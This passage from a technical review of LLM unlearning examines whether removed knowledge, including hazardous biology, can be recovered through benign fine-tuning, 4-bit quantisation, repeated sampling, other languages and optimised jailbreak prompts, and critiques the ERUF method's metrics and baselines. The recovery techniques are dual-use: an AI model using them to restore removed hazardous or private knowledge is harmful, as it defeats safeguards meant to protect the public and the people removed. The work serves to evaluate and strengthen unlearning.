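Further training can bring back forgotten knowledge even when the training text contains none of it. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, call this *benign relearning*. In one experiment, they unlearned Harry Potter from Llama 2 7B and then fine-tuned it on excerpts from which they had cut every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger". Before the fine-tuning, the unlearned model answered "Emily" when asked which character campaigns for the rights of house-elves. Afterwards it answered "Hermione Granger", a name that must have come from its weights. This kind of recovery succeeded more than 70% of the time when the unlearning had been light,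 and less often as the unlearning went further.

Hu and colleagues also used gradient ascent to make a model unlearn hazardous biology, then fine-tuned it on public articles of general knowledge. The average rating of its answers rose from 1.27 to 6.2 on a scale from 1 to 10. This evidence is less clear than the Hermione result because gradient ascent often leaves a model writing nonsense, and some of the increase may come from repairing its fluency.

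In a small experiment, Hu and colleagues had a model memorise lists of first names containing the pair "Anthony Mark", unlearned the lists, and then retrained it on only the part of each list up to and including "Anthony". When the pair had occurred seven times, the model produced "Mark" after "Anthony" in every test by the seventeenth training step. It did so 23% of the time when the pair had occurred three times, and never when it had occurred once. This suggests that unlearning made each name less likely but left the link between them in place, so retraining on the first name could bring back the second.

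This seems to imply that text on the same topic is the most dangerous, which was also the finding of an earlier benchmark. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, trace much of that finding to unequal training, because the sets of closely related text were larger and the model therefore received more updates from them. When the number of steps was equal, most of the advantage disappeared. For Harry Potter, even "lorem ipsum" filler worked about as well as text about the books.

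The form of the fine-tuning questions mattered more than whether they were about the forgotten authors. Yoon and colleagues unlearned ten TOFU authors, then tried to recover their full names by fine-tuning on one of two sets. The first contained other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born. The second asked for the full names of different authors. The second set brought back more of the names for all three unlearning methods. After unlearning with 50 steps of gradient ascent, fine-tuning on the first set recovered no names, while the second set recovered some within a few updates, even though only the first set contains the forgotten names.

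A customer who fine-tunes a model on ordinary questions and answers could restore forgotten facts without meaning to. Yoon and colleagues recommend paraphrasing the forget set into many sentence forms before unlearning. In their experiments, this reduced relearning and preserved more of the model's other knowledge.

### When relearning fails

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, classify unlearning by whether it damages retained knowledge and whether brief fine-tuning reverses it. The goal is forgetting that does no such damage and that nobody can reverse. These are some of their accuracies for Yi-6B, a Chinese open model, after a long series of removal requests:

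| Unlearning run | Forget set, unlearned | Forget set, relearned | Retain set, unlearned | Retain set, relearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, for comparison | 78.9% | – | 65.5% | – |
| Gradient ascent, low learning rate | 9.1% | 80.0% | 6.2% | 65.0% |
| Gradient ascent, high learning rate | 0.0% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| GradDiff on selected weights | 27.8% | 31.5% | 51.4% | 53.5% |

In both gradient ascent runs, relearning used the forget set itself, so new learning could account for some of the 80.0%. New learning does not explain the retain set's recovery well, because it rose from 6.2% to 65.0% although the model was not training on it. The first run had apparently suppressed nearly everything the model knew while destroying very little of it. In the second run, which used a higher learning rate, neither the forget-set knowledge nor the rest of what the model knew returned.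 The difference was already visible before relearning, when the hidden states on forget-set text had moved more than ten times as far in the second run as in the first.

Xu and colleagues call the last row "seemingly irreversible", and the caution is justified because the relearning text in that run was unrelated to the forget set. In their main experiments, a tenth of the forget set was enough to restore performance. The run in the last row also lowered the retain-set score by 14 points.

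They report that jailbreaks, example answers in the prompt and lower numerical precision all failed to restore models that had collapsed reversibly, but fine-tuning restored them. A developer who ran only the tests that need no further training would have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

### Rounding the weights

For models that still work normally, lower precision can be enough. *Quantisation* stores each weight in fewer bits so that the model needs less memory, and developers do it routinely. In the simplest version, N-bit quantisation replaces a weight w by

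Q(w) = Δ · round(w/Δ), where Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1)

and the maximum is taken over a block of weights. If the largest weight in a block is 0.8, the step Δ is 0.1 at 4 bits. Suppose unlearning moved one weight from 0.312 to 0.308. Both values round to 0.3, so quantisation cancels the change. At 8 bits the step is 0.00625, and the two values round to different numbers.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested gradient ascent and NPO on the MUSE benchmark in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*. At full precision, models unlearned with a retain loss kept on average 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget. When their weights were rounded to 4 bits, they kept 83%. For one version of gradient ascent on the Harry Potter books, the figure rose from 13% to about 89%. Rounding adds no information about the books, so new learning cannot explain the recovery.

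Quantization can bring back unlearned knowledge because developers deliberately keep the changes to the model small. Unlearning benchmarks use learning rates of 10⁻⁵ or less to protect the model's other abilities, compared with 3 × 10⁻⁴ for the original training of Llama 3 8B. Zhang and colleagues found that a larger learning rate on selected parts of the model reduces the recovery, but the results depend heavily on the settings. *QUAIL* (2026) confirms recovery above 80% in some settings and proposes training until the unlearned model's word scores differ from the original's by a safe margin. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) instead concentrates the change in a LoRA update so that individual weights move further.

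However, unlearning that survives quantisation may not survive further training. Hu and colleagues found that unlearning through LoRA made it easier for models to relearn the removed knowledge. Some methods fail at 4 bits, but *KUDA* (2026), which unlearns by moving the model's representations, reports no consistent recovery at 4 or 8 bits. Its 4-bit models did lose some general ability.

### Asking the same question many times

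Most benchmarks record one answer per question, with the model always choosing its most probable next word. Deployed chatbots usually sample from the probabilities, so a user who repeats a question gets different answers. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measure the most revealing of k answers:

leak@k = E[max(S₁, …, Sₖ)]

Each S is the score of one sampled answer, from 0 to 1. If answers are either right or wrong, and each is right with probability p, the measure becomes 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, the chance that at least one of k answers is right. With p = 0.01, a single answer reveals the fact 1% of the time, but at least one of 128 answers reveals it 72% of the time.

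On TOFU with Llama 3.2 1B, another model judged whether each answer implied the true one:

| Model | 1 sample | 16 samples | 128 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.288 | 0.723 | 0.886 |
| Retrained reference | 0.169 | 0.447 | 0.622 |
| GradDiff | 0.261 | 0.653 | 0.835 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.558 | 0.745 |
| Partial Model Collapse | 0.010 | 0.070 | 0.149 |
| RULE | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.041 |

NPO's score rises from 0.206 with one sample to 0.745 with 128, but guessing alone can produce much of that rise. The reference, which was not trained on the forgotten authors, still reaches 0.622. NPO exceeds it by only 0.037 with one sample and 0.123 with 128. Guessing can also produce a specific detail from the BBC articles. When asked which bus route would replace route 666 to Hel in Poland, the retrained reference gave the right number, 669, in at least one of 64 samples.

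RULE, the method Reisizadeh and colleagues propose, repeatedly samples the model during unlearning and adds the leaked answers to the forget set. It ends up far below the retrained reference model, so it suppresses too much if the goal is to match that model.

Further training can amplify right answers that an unlearned model gives only rarely, as an independent test of LUNAR showed in July 2026. After LUNAR had unlearned a set of invented contracts from Llama 2 7B, single answers were right about 5% of the time, but for about 30% of questions at least one of 16 answers was right. Reinforcement learning that rewarded right answers then raised the single-answer rate to 60%. Computing the reward requires the right answers, so this training could have taught the model some of them. The test also restored 45% of the answers without supplying any, by weakening one direction in the activations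 that was estimated from the unlearned model alone. Shen and colleagues' own attempt to reverse LUNAR's shift had recovered almost nothing.

### Asking in another language

Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, unlearned facts in TOFU from Llama 3 with UNLEARN, which subtracts a component of the weights, and required a forget quality above 0.1. They used translations of TOFU to ask for the same facts in five languages, with Hindi and Chinese also written in the Latin alphabet.

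After unlearning in English, the model passed the forget-quality test in English, Spanish, Italian and Hindi written in Latin letters, but failed it in Hindi written in its own script. Unlearning in Hindi transferred even less reliably to the other languages. Poor translation is unlikely to be the main reason, because bilingual reviewers approved at least 93% of the sampled translations in each language. Forget quality compares only probabilities, so this failure does not show that a Hindi speaker could extract the answers.

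Part of the explanation is in the weights, where Lizzo and Heck found a component that the languages share and a smaller remainder for each language. Subtracting the shared component caused forgetting in all of them, while subtracting one language's remainder mainly affected that language. A developer who estimates a subject's subspace from English prompts alone could therefore miss part of it. This evidence comes from one method and invented facts, and a model may store a real person's details differently.

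### When the test supplies the knowledge

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, argue that tests for remaining knowledge may themselves teach it to the model. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5, which predates TOFU and so had not been trained on its contents, on multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's invented authors. Accuracy on held-out questions rose significantly. Improvement on held-out TOFU questions therefore does not prove that an unlearned model had retained the answers.

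They raise a similar doubt about automatically optimised jailbreak prompts, which could encode the answers themselves rather than recover knowledge from the model. A prompt of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can carry about 100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits. One such prompt raised accuracy on about 1,300 hazardous-biology questions to nearly 55%. Each four-option answer takes 2 bits to record, so recording the answers to 55% of the questions takes about 1,300 × 2 × 0.55 = 1,430 bits.

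But the prompt could have room for the answers without containing them. Its designers optimised it on fewer than ten questions, which could not have revealed the answers to all the others. Any answers it does contain more likely came from the original model, because the optimisation also pulls the unlearned model's hidden states towards the original's. Feng and colleagues show that a prompt can carry knowledge from one model to another. They optimised a prompt on a copy of Llama 3.2 1B that had memorised the test, and the same prompt raised the ordinary model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%.

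Several of the results above withstand this objection. Deeb and Roger used independent facts, and their control model gained almost nothing from the same training. The relearning text did not contain Hermione's name, and quantisation involves no new text. For sampling, the retrained reference provides the baseline to subtract. Tests remain doubtful if they train on the forget set, or on similar TOFU questions, without giving the same training to a model that never had the knowledge.

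A second objection, that multiple-choice tests may overstate how much knowledge returns, is harder to answer. Feng and colleagues found that one optimised prompt gave 53.9% accuracy when they scored the letter of the chosen option, but only 26.3% when the model had to write out its answer. They found a similar gap after fine-tuning, particularly in models unlearned with NPO. Hu and colleagues had also found that an RMU model easily relearned multiple-choice questions but not sentence completions. Deeb and Roger's 88% comes entirely from multiple-choice questions, so it shows that the weights retain enough to recognise the right answer, but not necessarily enough to produce it. Testing V in both formats would measure the difference.

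### What strong resistance looks like

The ideal control for knowledge from pretraining is a model whose developers left the subject out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) built such models with 6.9 billion parameters by filtering out text related to biological threats. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens about the subject, whereas safeguards added after training had typically failed within a few dozen steps. Filtering did not measurably reduce the models' other abilities. They could still use hazardous information that appeared in the prompt, so filtering does not limit what a model can do with information it finds through a search engine.

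Filtering requires a new pretraining run, but distillation can make an existing model almost as resistant to relearning. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* describes a method that unlearns the subject, adds noise to a copy of the weights, and trains that copy to imitate the unlearned model's outputs. The noise damages all of the copy's knowledge, including what unlearning only hid, and the imitation restores only what appears in those outputs. On small language and arithmetic tasks, the strongest version resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data. However, it used 60% to 80% as much computation as retraining, which is most of the computation that unlearning is meant to save.

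## What did a complete subject-specific method achieve?

Mahmood and colleagues built a complete system for removing named people from a language model. It starts from each person's direction in the activations and produces new weights, so it could in principle combine the precision of a runtime edit with the permanence of training. They first posted it in January 2026 as the Knowledge Immunization Framework and had renamed it ERUF by the fifth version, in late May. They tested it on ten open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters.

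### From five kinds of prompt to a signature

The main subjects are 11 musical acts, among them Beyoncé, Eminem and the band Queen. Mahmood and colleagues collected 604 facts about them from Wikipedia and Wikidata and put the facts into templates, which gave 5,824 prompts of five kinds:

- *Direct* prompts ask for a fact, such as a singer's occupation (2,416 prompts).
- *Implicit* prompts mostly ask the model to confirm a true fact (1,360).
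- *Contextual* prompts put the question in a setting, such as research for a project (1,184).
- *Misleading* prompts state a false fact and ask whether it is right (732).
- *Reasoning* prompts ask for an explanation, such as how a fact affected the person's career (132).

The software runs these prompts through the model, records activations inside every MLP block and averages them over the tokens. The person's *signature* is the mean difference between these activations and those from a contrast set.

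The early version used random Gaussian noise as the contrast, and the later one uses real prompts about other people. This change was important because noise contains no grammar, question or person, so the difference from noise includes everything that the prompts about Beyoncé share with any other English question. With the noise contrast, Mahmood and colleagues reported a Cohen's d (the gap between two means in units of standard deviation) that averaged 3.66 at its peak across layers, and they counted anything above 0.8 as large. But almost any English text would be that far from noise, so the figure is weak evidence of anything specific to Beyoncé. The fifth version lists an effect size of only about 0.82 before unlearning.

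The early version also mishandled vectors of different sizes. It recorded activations at three points in each MLP block, and in Llama 3.1 8B the vectors at two of those points have more entries than the hidden state. If a signature had more entries than the hidden state, the software dropped the extra ones. The remaining entries do not correspond to those of the hidden state, so the shortened signature would point in an arbitrary direction. It is unclear how often this happened.

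### From a runtime edit to an adapter

A small module, which Mahmood and colleagues call a capsule, then damps the signature v while the model runs:

h′ = h − g · (v · h)v, where g = σ(k(z − τ))

Here z is the number of standard deviations by which the hidden state's projection onto v exceeds its usual value, and σ is the logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. With the published settings, τ = 3 and k = 1.6, the capsule subtracts about 4% of the projection at z = 1, 50% at z = 3 and 96% at z = 5.

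The capsule is temporary. Each time its gate opens, the software saves the prompt x, the answer y⁺ that the model gives with the capsule, and the answer y⁻ that it gives without. These records become the training data for a LoRA adapter, a small trained addition to frozen weights like the one in ReGLU. ERUF's adapter has rank 4, which means that it can write to only four directions in each matrix's output, so for a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 entries it trains about 33,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The training loss is

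L = L_DPO + 0.03 · L_UL + 0.02 · L_name + 0.03 · L_KL + 5 · L_EWC

L_DPO is the preference loss, which makes y⁺ more likely relative to y⁻. L_UL penalises the tokens of the original factual answer, and L_name penalises the tokens of the subject's name:

L_name = −(1/T) Σ log(1 − total probability of the name tokens at step t)

The sum runs over the T steps of the answer y⁺. A step contributes 0.69 to the sum if the name tokens have a total probability of 0.5 at that step, and 0.01 if their total probability is 0.01. The last two terms protect everything else by keeping the model's predictions on unrelated prompts close to the original ones (L_KL) and discouraging changes to weights that matter for about 800 such prompts (L_EWC).

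The lasting change therefore comes from an output loss. L has no term for the signature or any hidden state. The capsule influences the final model only by selecting prompts and supplying the wording of the preferred answers, and a developer could in principle get similar training data by writing refusals.

The adapter also modifies three of the attention matrices, while the signature comes from the MLP blocks, whose weights are unchanged. Under Hong and colleagues' trace test, every concept vector would therefore have a similarity of 1 with the original. *LUNE*, by Liu, Chen and colleagues, likewise trains only low-rank adapters and freezes the rest of the model. Unless the developer merges such an adapter into the weights, anyone who has the files can detach it, much as they could remove a runtime edit.

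### Two measures and three outcomes

Mahmood and colleagues judge the result mainly by two numbers. The *subject mention rate* (SMR) is the percentage of prompts on which the model's answer contains the subject's name. *EL10* summarises how much probability the model gives to the name's tokens in the first ten steps of its answer. Together they define three outcomes:

- Type I, if SMR is at most 5% and EL10 is below 1. The early version called this "true erasure", and the later one calls it attenuation.
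- Type II, or obfuscation, if SMR is at most 5% but EL10 is above 1.
- Type III, or instability, if SMR is above 5%.

These are averages over three training runs:

| Model | SMR | EL10 | Outcome assigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.00% | 0.020 | Type I |
| Mistral 3B | 0.52% | 0.054 | Type I |
| Llama 8B | 1.10% | 0.054 | Type I |
| Qwen 14B | 0.52% | 0.035 | Type I |
| Qwen 32B | 0.08% | 0.024 | Type I |
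| Llama 3B | 0.00% | 3.06 | Type II |
| DeepSeek 8B | 0.00% | 6.19 | Type II |
| Qwen 8B | 3.33% | 11.03 | Type II |
| Qwen 3B | 0.43% | 1.46 | Type III |
| DeepSeek 3B | 45.6% | 15.39 | Type III |

Half of the models fall outside the first type. Mahmood and colleagues suggest that the Qwen and DeepSeek models, which they class as reasoning models, spread a fact over long chains of reasoning, so only large models can separate it from the rest. A simpler explanation, that the method is less reliable on small models, fits the table nearly as well. Llama 3B, which is not a reasoning model, also fails. The type labels don't always follow the definitions either, since Qwen 3B's averages would make it Type II.

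A low SMR is easy to achieve. A model scores zero if it answers every question about Beyoncé with "I can't help with that". It also scores zero if it replies "She was born in Houston in 1981", which reveals two facts without using her name.

### How much did the models forget?

On TOFU's 10% split, ERUF gave Llama 2 7B a forget quality of 0.99 and a model utility of 0.62, the same utility as the retrained reference. Mahmood and colleagues compare this forget quality with figures from Fan and colleagues, 0.45 for SimNPO and 0.29 for NPO. All three values are far above the 0.05 threshold, so the differences between them mean little, although Mahmood and colleagues describe the SimNPO and NPO results as weak erasure. SimNPO's utility was also 0.62, and ERUF's 0.99 comes from a single run, so the TOFU results give little reason to rank ERUF above SimNPO.

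The tests with indirect questions are better evidence. Mahmood and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B with 1,474 prompts designed to bring back the forgotten musicians. Some ask for a profile outright, while others use nicknames, descriptions, quiz clues, several weak hints at once, simulated conversations or another language. The researchers used a deliberately permissive rule, counting a prompt as a recovery if the answer contained a known name for the person or at least 15% of a list of associated keywords, or if the model gave the person's tokens a probability mass of at least 0.02 over the first eight steps. By this rule, recovery fell from 63.89% to 20.15%. This large drop extends to wordings that the training did not use, although a fifth of the prompts still counted as recoveries.

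A smaller audit replaced the person's usual name with clues such as "Detroit rapper associated with Slim Shady". The model identified the person in 31.1% of answers before unlearning and 7.0% after.

In both tests the model gave one answer per prompt and always chose its most probable next token, which can hide what a user would get by asking repeatedly. A further 488 RWKU-style probes suggest that this matters. The share of answers naming the person fell from 53.1% to 5.7%, a drop of 89%, but the probability mass on the person's tokens fell only from 0.056 to 0.029, a drop of 48%.

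Mahmood and colleagues also used RWKU's own probes for the four musicians who appear in both datasets. These measure how much of the right answer the model reproduces, so they can detect a leaked birthplace as well as a leaked name:

| Type of probe | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 0.742 | 0.362 |
| Adversarial prompts | 0.539 | 0.281 |
| Fill-in-the-blank sentences | 0.788 | 0.601 |

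About half of the recall survived ERUF when tested with questions, and three-quarters when tested with fill-in-the-blank sentences. For Taylor Swift, the fill-in-the-blank score fell only from 0.9 to 0.8. This gap between the two tests was wider in the model that Jin and colleagues trained to decline questions. The resemblance makes sense, because ERUF's adapter also learns from prompts and preferred replies.

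### EL10 measures what the training penalises

The distinction between attenuation and obfuscation is based on EL10, which is a probability of output words and does not measure hidden states at any layer. A model could score near zero while a probe recovered every fact about the subject from layer 20, as happened with other methods in Reisizadeh and colleagues' experiments.

The training also lowers almost exactly what EL10 measures. L_name penalises the probability of name tokens throughout the preferred answer, and EL10 measures the probability of name tokens at the start of the trained model's answer. On Llama 3.1 8B, leaving out L_name raised EL10 from 0.066 to 1.275, enough to cross the threshold between attenuation and obfuscation. (An earlier version of the paper gives 0.275 for the same experiment.) Leaving out L_UL raised it to 1.098. L_UL is also computed from word probabilities,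 although Mahmood and colleagues describe it as pressure on the representation. These ablations therefore show that penalties on output words produce a low EL10, but not that the representation has changed.

The effect also weakens as the answer continues. In one comparison, unlearning reduced the probability mass on the name by 95.6% over the first ten steps but by only 30.8% over the first thirty. This would happen if the model began with a refusal and then returned to the subject.

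EL10 also has problems of scale. Mahmood and colleagues call it a ratio in the table of ten models, where it reaches 15.39, but even a sum of ten probabilities cannot exceed 10. In a separate test on ten famous people, most values are around 10⁻⁵, so every model would count as a success under a threshold of 1 before any unlearning.

That test also shows that EL10 tracks a model's answers only loosely. Before unlearning, the model named Gordon Ramsay and Taylor Swift equally often, in 83% of answers about each, but Ramsay's EL10 was 0.0496 and Swift's was 0.00000089, about 56,000 times lower. Perhaps Swift's name tended to appear after the tenth token. Whatever the reason, a model can have a very low EL10 for a person it readily identifies. EL10 may also be hard to reproduce, because two rows in the appendix for the same random seed agree on everything except EL10, which is 0.057 in one and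 4.27 in the other.

### What changed in the hidden states

The fifth version contains some direct evidence about activations. Hidden states moved 5.9 times as far on prompts about the people to be forgotten as on unrelated prompts, so the adapter's effect is selective. But distance alone does not show what information the model lost. A model trained to refuse questions about Beyoncé will also have different hidden states on those questions, whether or not it still stores the answers. Lee and colleagues also found that overall similarity between hidden states is a poor guide to knowledge.

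The signature's effect size is more informative because it measures separation along the direction ERUF was designed to suppress. It fell from about 0.82 to between 0.60 and 0.67, depending on the run, so at least 73% of the separation remained. This supports describing the result as mild "attenuation" far better than EL10 does. A model that had never read about Beyoncé would still process her name differently from someone else's, so zero would not be the right target. Without a retrained reference model, we can't tell how much of the remaining separation comes from knowledge about her and how much comes from her name alone.

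### Baselines that hardly moved

ERUF looks strong beside the other methods Mahmood and colleagues tested, but some of those methods seem to have had almost no effect. The comparison lists a hidden-state drift of 0.00 for both LUNAR and SimNPO.

This is surprising for LUNAR, because its loss directly requires activations on the forget set to move. The drift may have been measured before the layer that LUNAR changes. *TULIP* describes LUNAR as updating a single matrix in a single layer, so hidden states before that layer stay identical to the original model's. That would not explain the result for SimNPO, which normally trains weights throughout the model. The drift figures are also hard to reconcile with another column of the same comparison, in which the baselines give the subject's name far more probability over thirty steps than the original model does. That could not happen if their hidden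 states had not moved at all.

Tuning is the likelier problem. Mahmood and colleagues took each baseline's settings from the paper that introduced it, and those papers used other subjects and often other models. *Opt-Out* (2024) introduced a method for removing everything a model knows about a person. In its own experiments on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the score for word overlap with the forgotten answers fell from 63.7 to 6.3, and the probability of those answers fell from 40.7% to 2.2%. But in Mahmood and colleagues' RWKU-style test, the method had almost no effect. The model named the forgotten person in 54.1% of answers, compared with 53.1% before unlearning, and scored 72.0% on factual questions both before and after. ERUF's advantage over Opt-Out in that test is therefore effectively an advantage over the unmodified model.

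The fairest comparison would be with ReGLU, by Xiao and colleagues, because it also trains a LoRA adapter and uses the activations, but it too was run with borrowed settings. A convincing comparison would tune every method on the same musicians until each caused the same loss of general ability, then measure forgetting.

### The cost to other knowledge

The model kept most of its general ability, with accuracy changing by less than one percentage point on six of eight standard tests. Accuracy fell from 78.9% to 74.5% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, and from 59.9% to 56.0% on SocialIQA, which covers everyday social situations. The training prompts may explain the drop on BoolQ. Many of the implicit and misleading prompts are yes-or-no questions whose preferred answers are the capsule's suppressed ones, so the model may have become worse at saying yes or no in general.

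Damage to neighbouring subjects is a more serious concern when a method is presented as specific to one person. Mahmood and colleagues acknowledge damage to the model's knowledge of related musicians but do not quantify it.

Their test on ten famous people indirectly measures the effect on people who weren't targeted. They removed five people first, including Barack Obama and Beyoncé, and the other five later. Removing the first five lowered the rate at which the model named the second five from 80% to 57%, though nothing in that stage targeted them. Angelina Jolie's rate fell from 83% to 33%, while Taylor Swift's did not change. The individual rates are all multiples of one-sixth, which suggests six prompts per person, so they are rough. Across all five people, though, the model lost about 7 of the original 24 mentions. A shared profession doesn't easily explain the uneven losses, since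 Jolie is an actor and Swift is a singer like Beyoncé. The adapter seems to have learned partly to avoid naming famous people.

The same test includes a small case of suppression without attenuation. After the first stage, the model never named Muhammad Ali, but his EL10 had risen about fivefold. His score then fell to almost nothing after the second stage, which targeted other people. None of the first five people reappeared in the answers when the second adapter replaced the first.

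### What the revisions fixed and which tests are missing

The later version is more cautious than the first. In January, Mahmood and colleagues reported "scale-independent true erasure" in standard models, a category that covered Llama and Mistral. The result for Llama 3B contradicts that claim, and the later version treats it as an exception. "Attenuation" is a more defensible word than "erasure". The paper also became stronger by replacing the noise contrast, adding the removal of people in two batches and testing indirect questions.

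Three tests that bear directly on the claim are missing, even from the appendices. One is a relearning test, which would show whether fine-tuning on facts about some of the musicians brings back facts about the others. Mahmood and colleagues warn that they can offer no guarantee against determined fine-tuning or future jailbreaks. Recovery could well be quick, because the MLP weights are unchanged and only a rank-4 adapter is blocking the facts.

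They also did not train a new probe on the unlearned model. They measured the effect size along one direction chosen beforehand, and the facts might be readable along others. The third gap is that they give no table of scores on neighbouring subjects, such as other singers of the same generation, before and after unlearning.

Quantisation is a partial exception. Mahmood and colleagues had only one graphics card, so they ran their experiments on models already compressed to 4 bits, and the suppression worked there. But the adapter was separate from the compressed weights. A developer who merged it into full-precision weights and then quantised them might lose some of its small changes, as Zhang and colleagues observed with other methods.

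## Which approach forgets more deeply, and does the choice of subspace matter?

The most useful evidence on which family forgets more deeply comes from studies that ran output losses and activation losses on the same model with the same data and tests. None of the studies below includes a pure runtime edit, so they compare ways of training the weights. ERUF's comparison with other methods can't answer the question, because the other methods ran with settings borrowed from other experiments. Figures from separate papers are also weak evidence, since the same method can pass a test in one paper and fail it in another.

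### Depth scores on TOFU

The Unlearning Depth Score measures how much of a forgotten answer has been removed from the hidden states, from 0 (intact) to 1 (as absent as in the retrained reference). To rank eight methods, Lee and colleagues used each one to train 18 to 24 versions of Llama 3.2 1B on TOFU's 10% split. They then picked one version per method using a combined score for memorisation, privacy and utility, which did not include depth.

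| Method | Loss defined on | Depth score | Match to the reference on membership tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNDIAL | Outputs | 0.871 | 0.091 |
| AltPO | Outputs | 0.816 | 0.952 |
| SimNPO | Outputs | 0.739 | 0.816 |
| DPO with "I don't know" | Outputs | 0.686 | 0.757 |
| RMU | Activations | 0.667 | 0.711 |
| NPO | Outputs | 0.619 | 0.875 |
| GradDiff | Outputs | 0.515 | 0.789 |
| Refusal training | Outputs | 0.251 | 0.000 |

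RMU, the only method here with an activation target, ranks fifth, so an activation target does not by itself make forgetting deeper. The methods that use output losses differ from one another far more than RMU differs from the middle of the list. Only UNDIAL and AltPO score above 0.77, the threshold that best separated models trained on the forget set from models never trained on it.

UNDIAL takes the predictions of a frozen copy of the model, lowers the correct word's score by a fixed amount, and trains the model to imitate the adjusted predictions. Its hidden states come closest to those of a model that doesn't know the subject, but its membership results are far from the reference's. The depth score is capped, which hides any overshoot and may partly explain this mismatch.

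Each row shows one chosen configuration, and the ranking is sensitive to the settings. When Lee and colleagues included depth in the selection criteria, NPO's best learning rate rose from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁵ and its depth score rose by 0.199, to about 0.82, moving it from below RMU to level with AltPO. RMU may also have been at a disadvantage, because Lee and colleagues varied its target layer but kept the length of its target vector at 10, and the right length depends on the layer. Song and colleagues' tests included GradDiff and RMU models with depth scores of at least 0.97, so either kind of loss can produce deep forgetting if applied strongly enough.

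The result for refusal training is more robust. All 18 configurations scored between 0.039 and 0.253, so refusal training produces shallow forgetting whichever one Lee and colleagues picked.

### What PARS adds to NPO

PARS is NPO plus an activation loss that trains the model so that probes on its hidden states fail. Comparing PARS with plain NPO therefore nearly isolates the benefit of the activation loss. Reisizadeh and colleagues made this comparison on TOFU with Llama 3.2 1B. Each column below gives the percentage of questions on which an answer implied the true one. The second column counts a question if any of 64 sampled answers implied the true one.

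| Model | Forgotten authors | Forgotten authors, 64 samples | Forgotten authors, after relearning | Retained authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 26.7 | 84.3 | – | 30.9 |
| GradDiff | 22.4 | 80.5 | 31.9 | 35.0 |
| NPO | 18.6 | 75.9 | 20.4 | 29.6 |
| SimNPO | 15.6 | 76.4 | 22.4 | 32.2 |
| RMU | 17.4 | 96.7 | 26.4 | 35.4 |
| PARS | 13.0 | 73.7 | 20.4 | 34.7 |

PARS leaves the fewest forgotten answers recoverable when the model answers once. With 64 samples, its lead over NPO shrinks to about two points. The two methods tie after relearning, but PARS preserves more of the knowledge the model was meant to keep. The GradDiff model scores higher after relearning than the original model, which suggests that relearning taught it some answers anew.

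Reisizadeh and colleagues also report a membership score, where lower values mean weaker signs of memorisation. The original model scores −1.8, the other methods score between −3.1 and −6.3, and PARS scores −104.6. The researchers treat the PARS result as a success, but they give no score for a retrained reference. A score so far from all the others more likely means that the model assigns abnormally low probability to the forgotten text, which would itself reveal what the developer tried to remove.

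The gain is clearer on the BBC articles in MUSE. Two of the competing methods were designed for robustness. SURE trains selected parts of the model at a higher learning rate, and SAM (sharpness-aware minimisation) optimises for weights at which small changes do not undo the unlearning.

| Model | Continues articles word for word: unlearned, then relearned | Answers questions about them: unlearned, then relearned | Retained knowledge |
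|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.3 | 63.7 | 55.2 |
| NPO | 0.3, then 41.5 | 41.3, then 50.1 | 41.8 |
| SURE | 0.0, then 39.5 | 38.7, then 49.5 | 40.7 |
| NPO with SAM | 0.0, then 41.3 | 42.3, then 50.1 | 42.6 |
| PARS | 0.9, then 26.8 | 40.1, then 45.3 | 41.7 |

After relearning, PARS is almost 13 points better than the next-best method at suppressing recall of the text but only about 4 points better at suppressing recall of the facts, probably because its probes learn to predict every next word of the articles, so the training mostly targets verbatim recall. Reisizadeh and colleagues report the improvements over SAM quoted earlier, 61% and 19%, but the scores in their own table work out at about 35% and 10%.

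### Relearning restores the high-variance directions first

The results so far suggest that the family of the loss matters less than one might expect. Xiao and colleagues offer a reason, which is that losses of both kinds mainly change the few directions along which the activations vary most. They then fine-tuned the unlearned models and measured how far the activations moved back along each direction:

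recovery = (unlearned − relearned) / (unlearned − original)

where each term is the hidden state's coordinate along that direction. If the coordinate was 5 in the original model, 1 after unlearning and 4.6 after relearning, recovery is −3.6/−4 = 0.9. Along the highest-variance directions it was often above 0.9, and it was much lower along the minor ones. The pattern was the same for gradient ascent, NPO, RMU and another activation loss.

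Xiao and colleagues derive an approximate law for this:

recovery ≈ 1 − exp(−c · s² · T)

Recovery along a direction is 1 − e^(−c · s² · T), where s² is the variance of the activations along that direction, T is the number of relearning steps and c is a constant. If c · s² · T is 3 for a prominent direction, recovery is 1 − e⁻³, or 95%. For a direction with a hundredth of the variance, c · s² · T is 0.03 and recovery is 3%.

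By this formula, an attacker who trained for 100 times as many steps would also restore the minor direction, so the law describes a delay rather than removal. Xiao and colleagues argue that longer training may still not restore it, because different texts pull a minor direction in different ways and their gradients mostly cancel. The derivation treats the model as linear near its starting weights and assumes that the attacker's text varies along the same directions as the forget set. The second assumption is reasonable when the attacker fine-tunes on similar facts. The law covers only hidden states, so a relearning test is needed to show whether the answers return with them.

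### Keeping shared directions out of the update

If changes along shared directions are easy to reverse, a developer can try to keep unlearning away from them. Sondej and Yang introduced one way to do this in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025). For a single token, the update to a linear layer is the product of two vectors:

ΔW = −η · g · aᵀ

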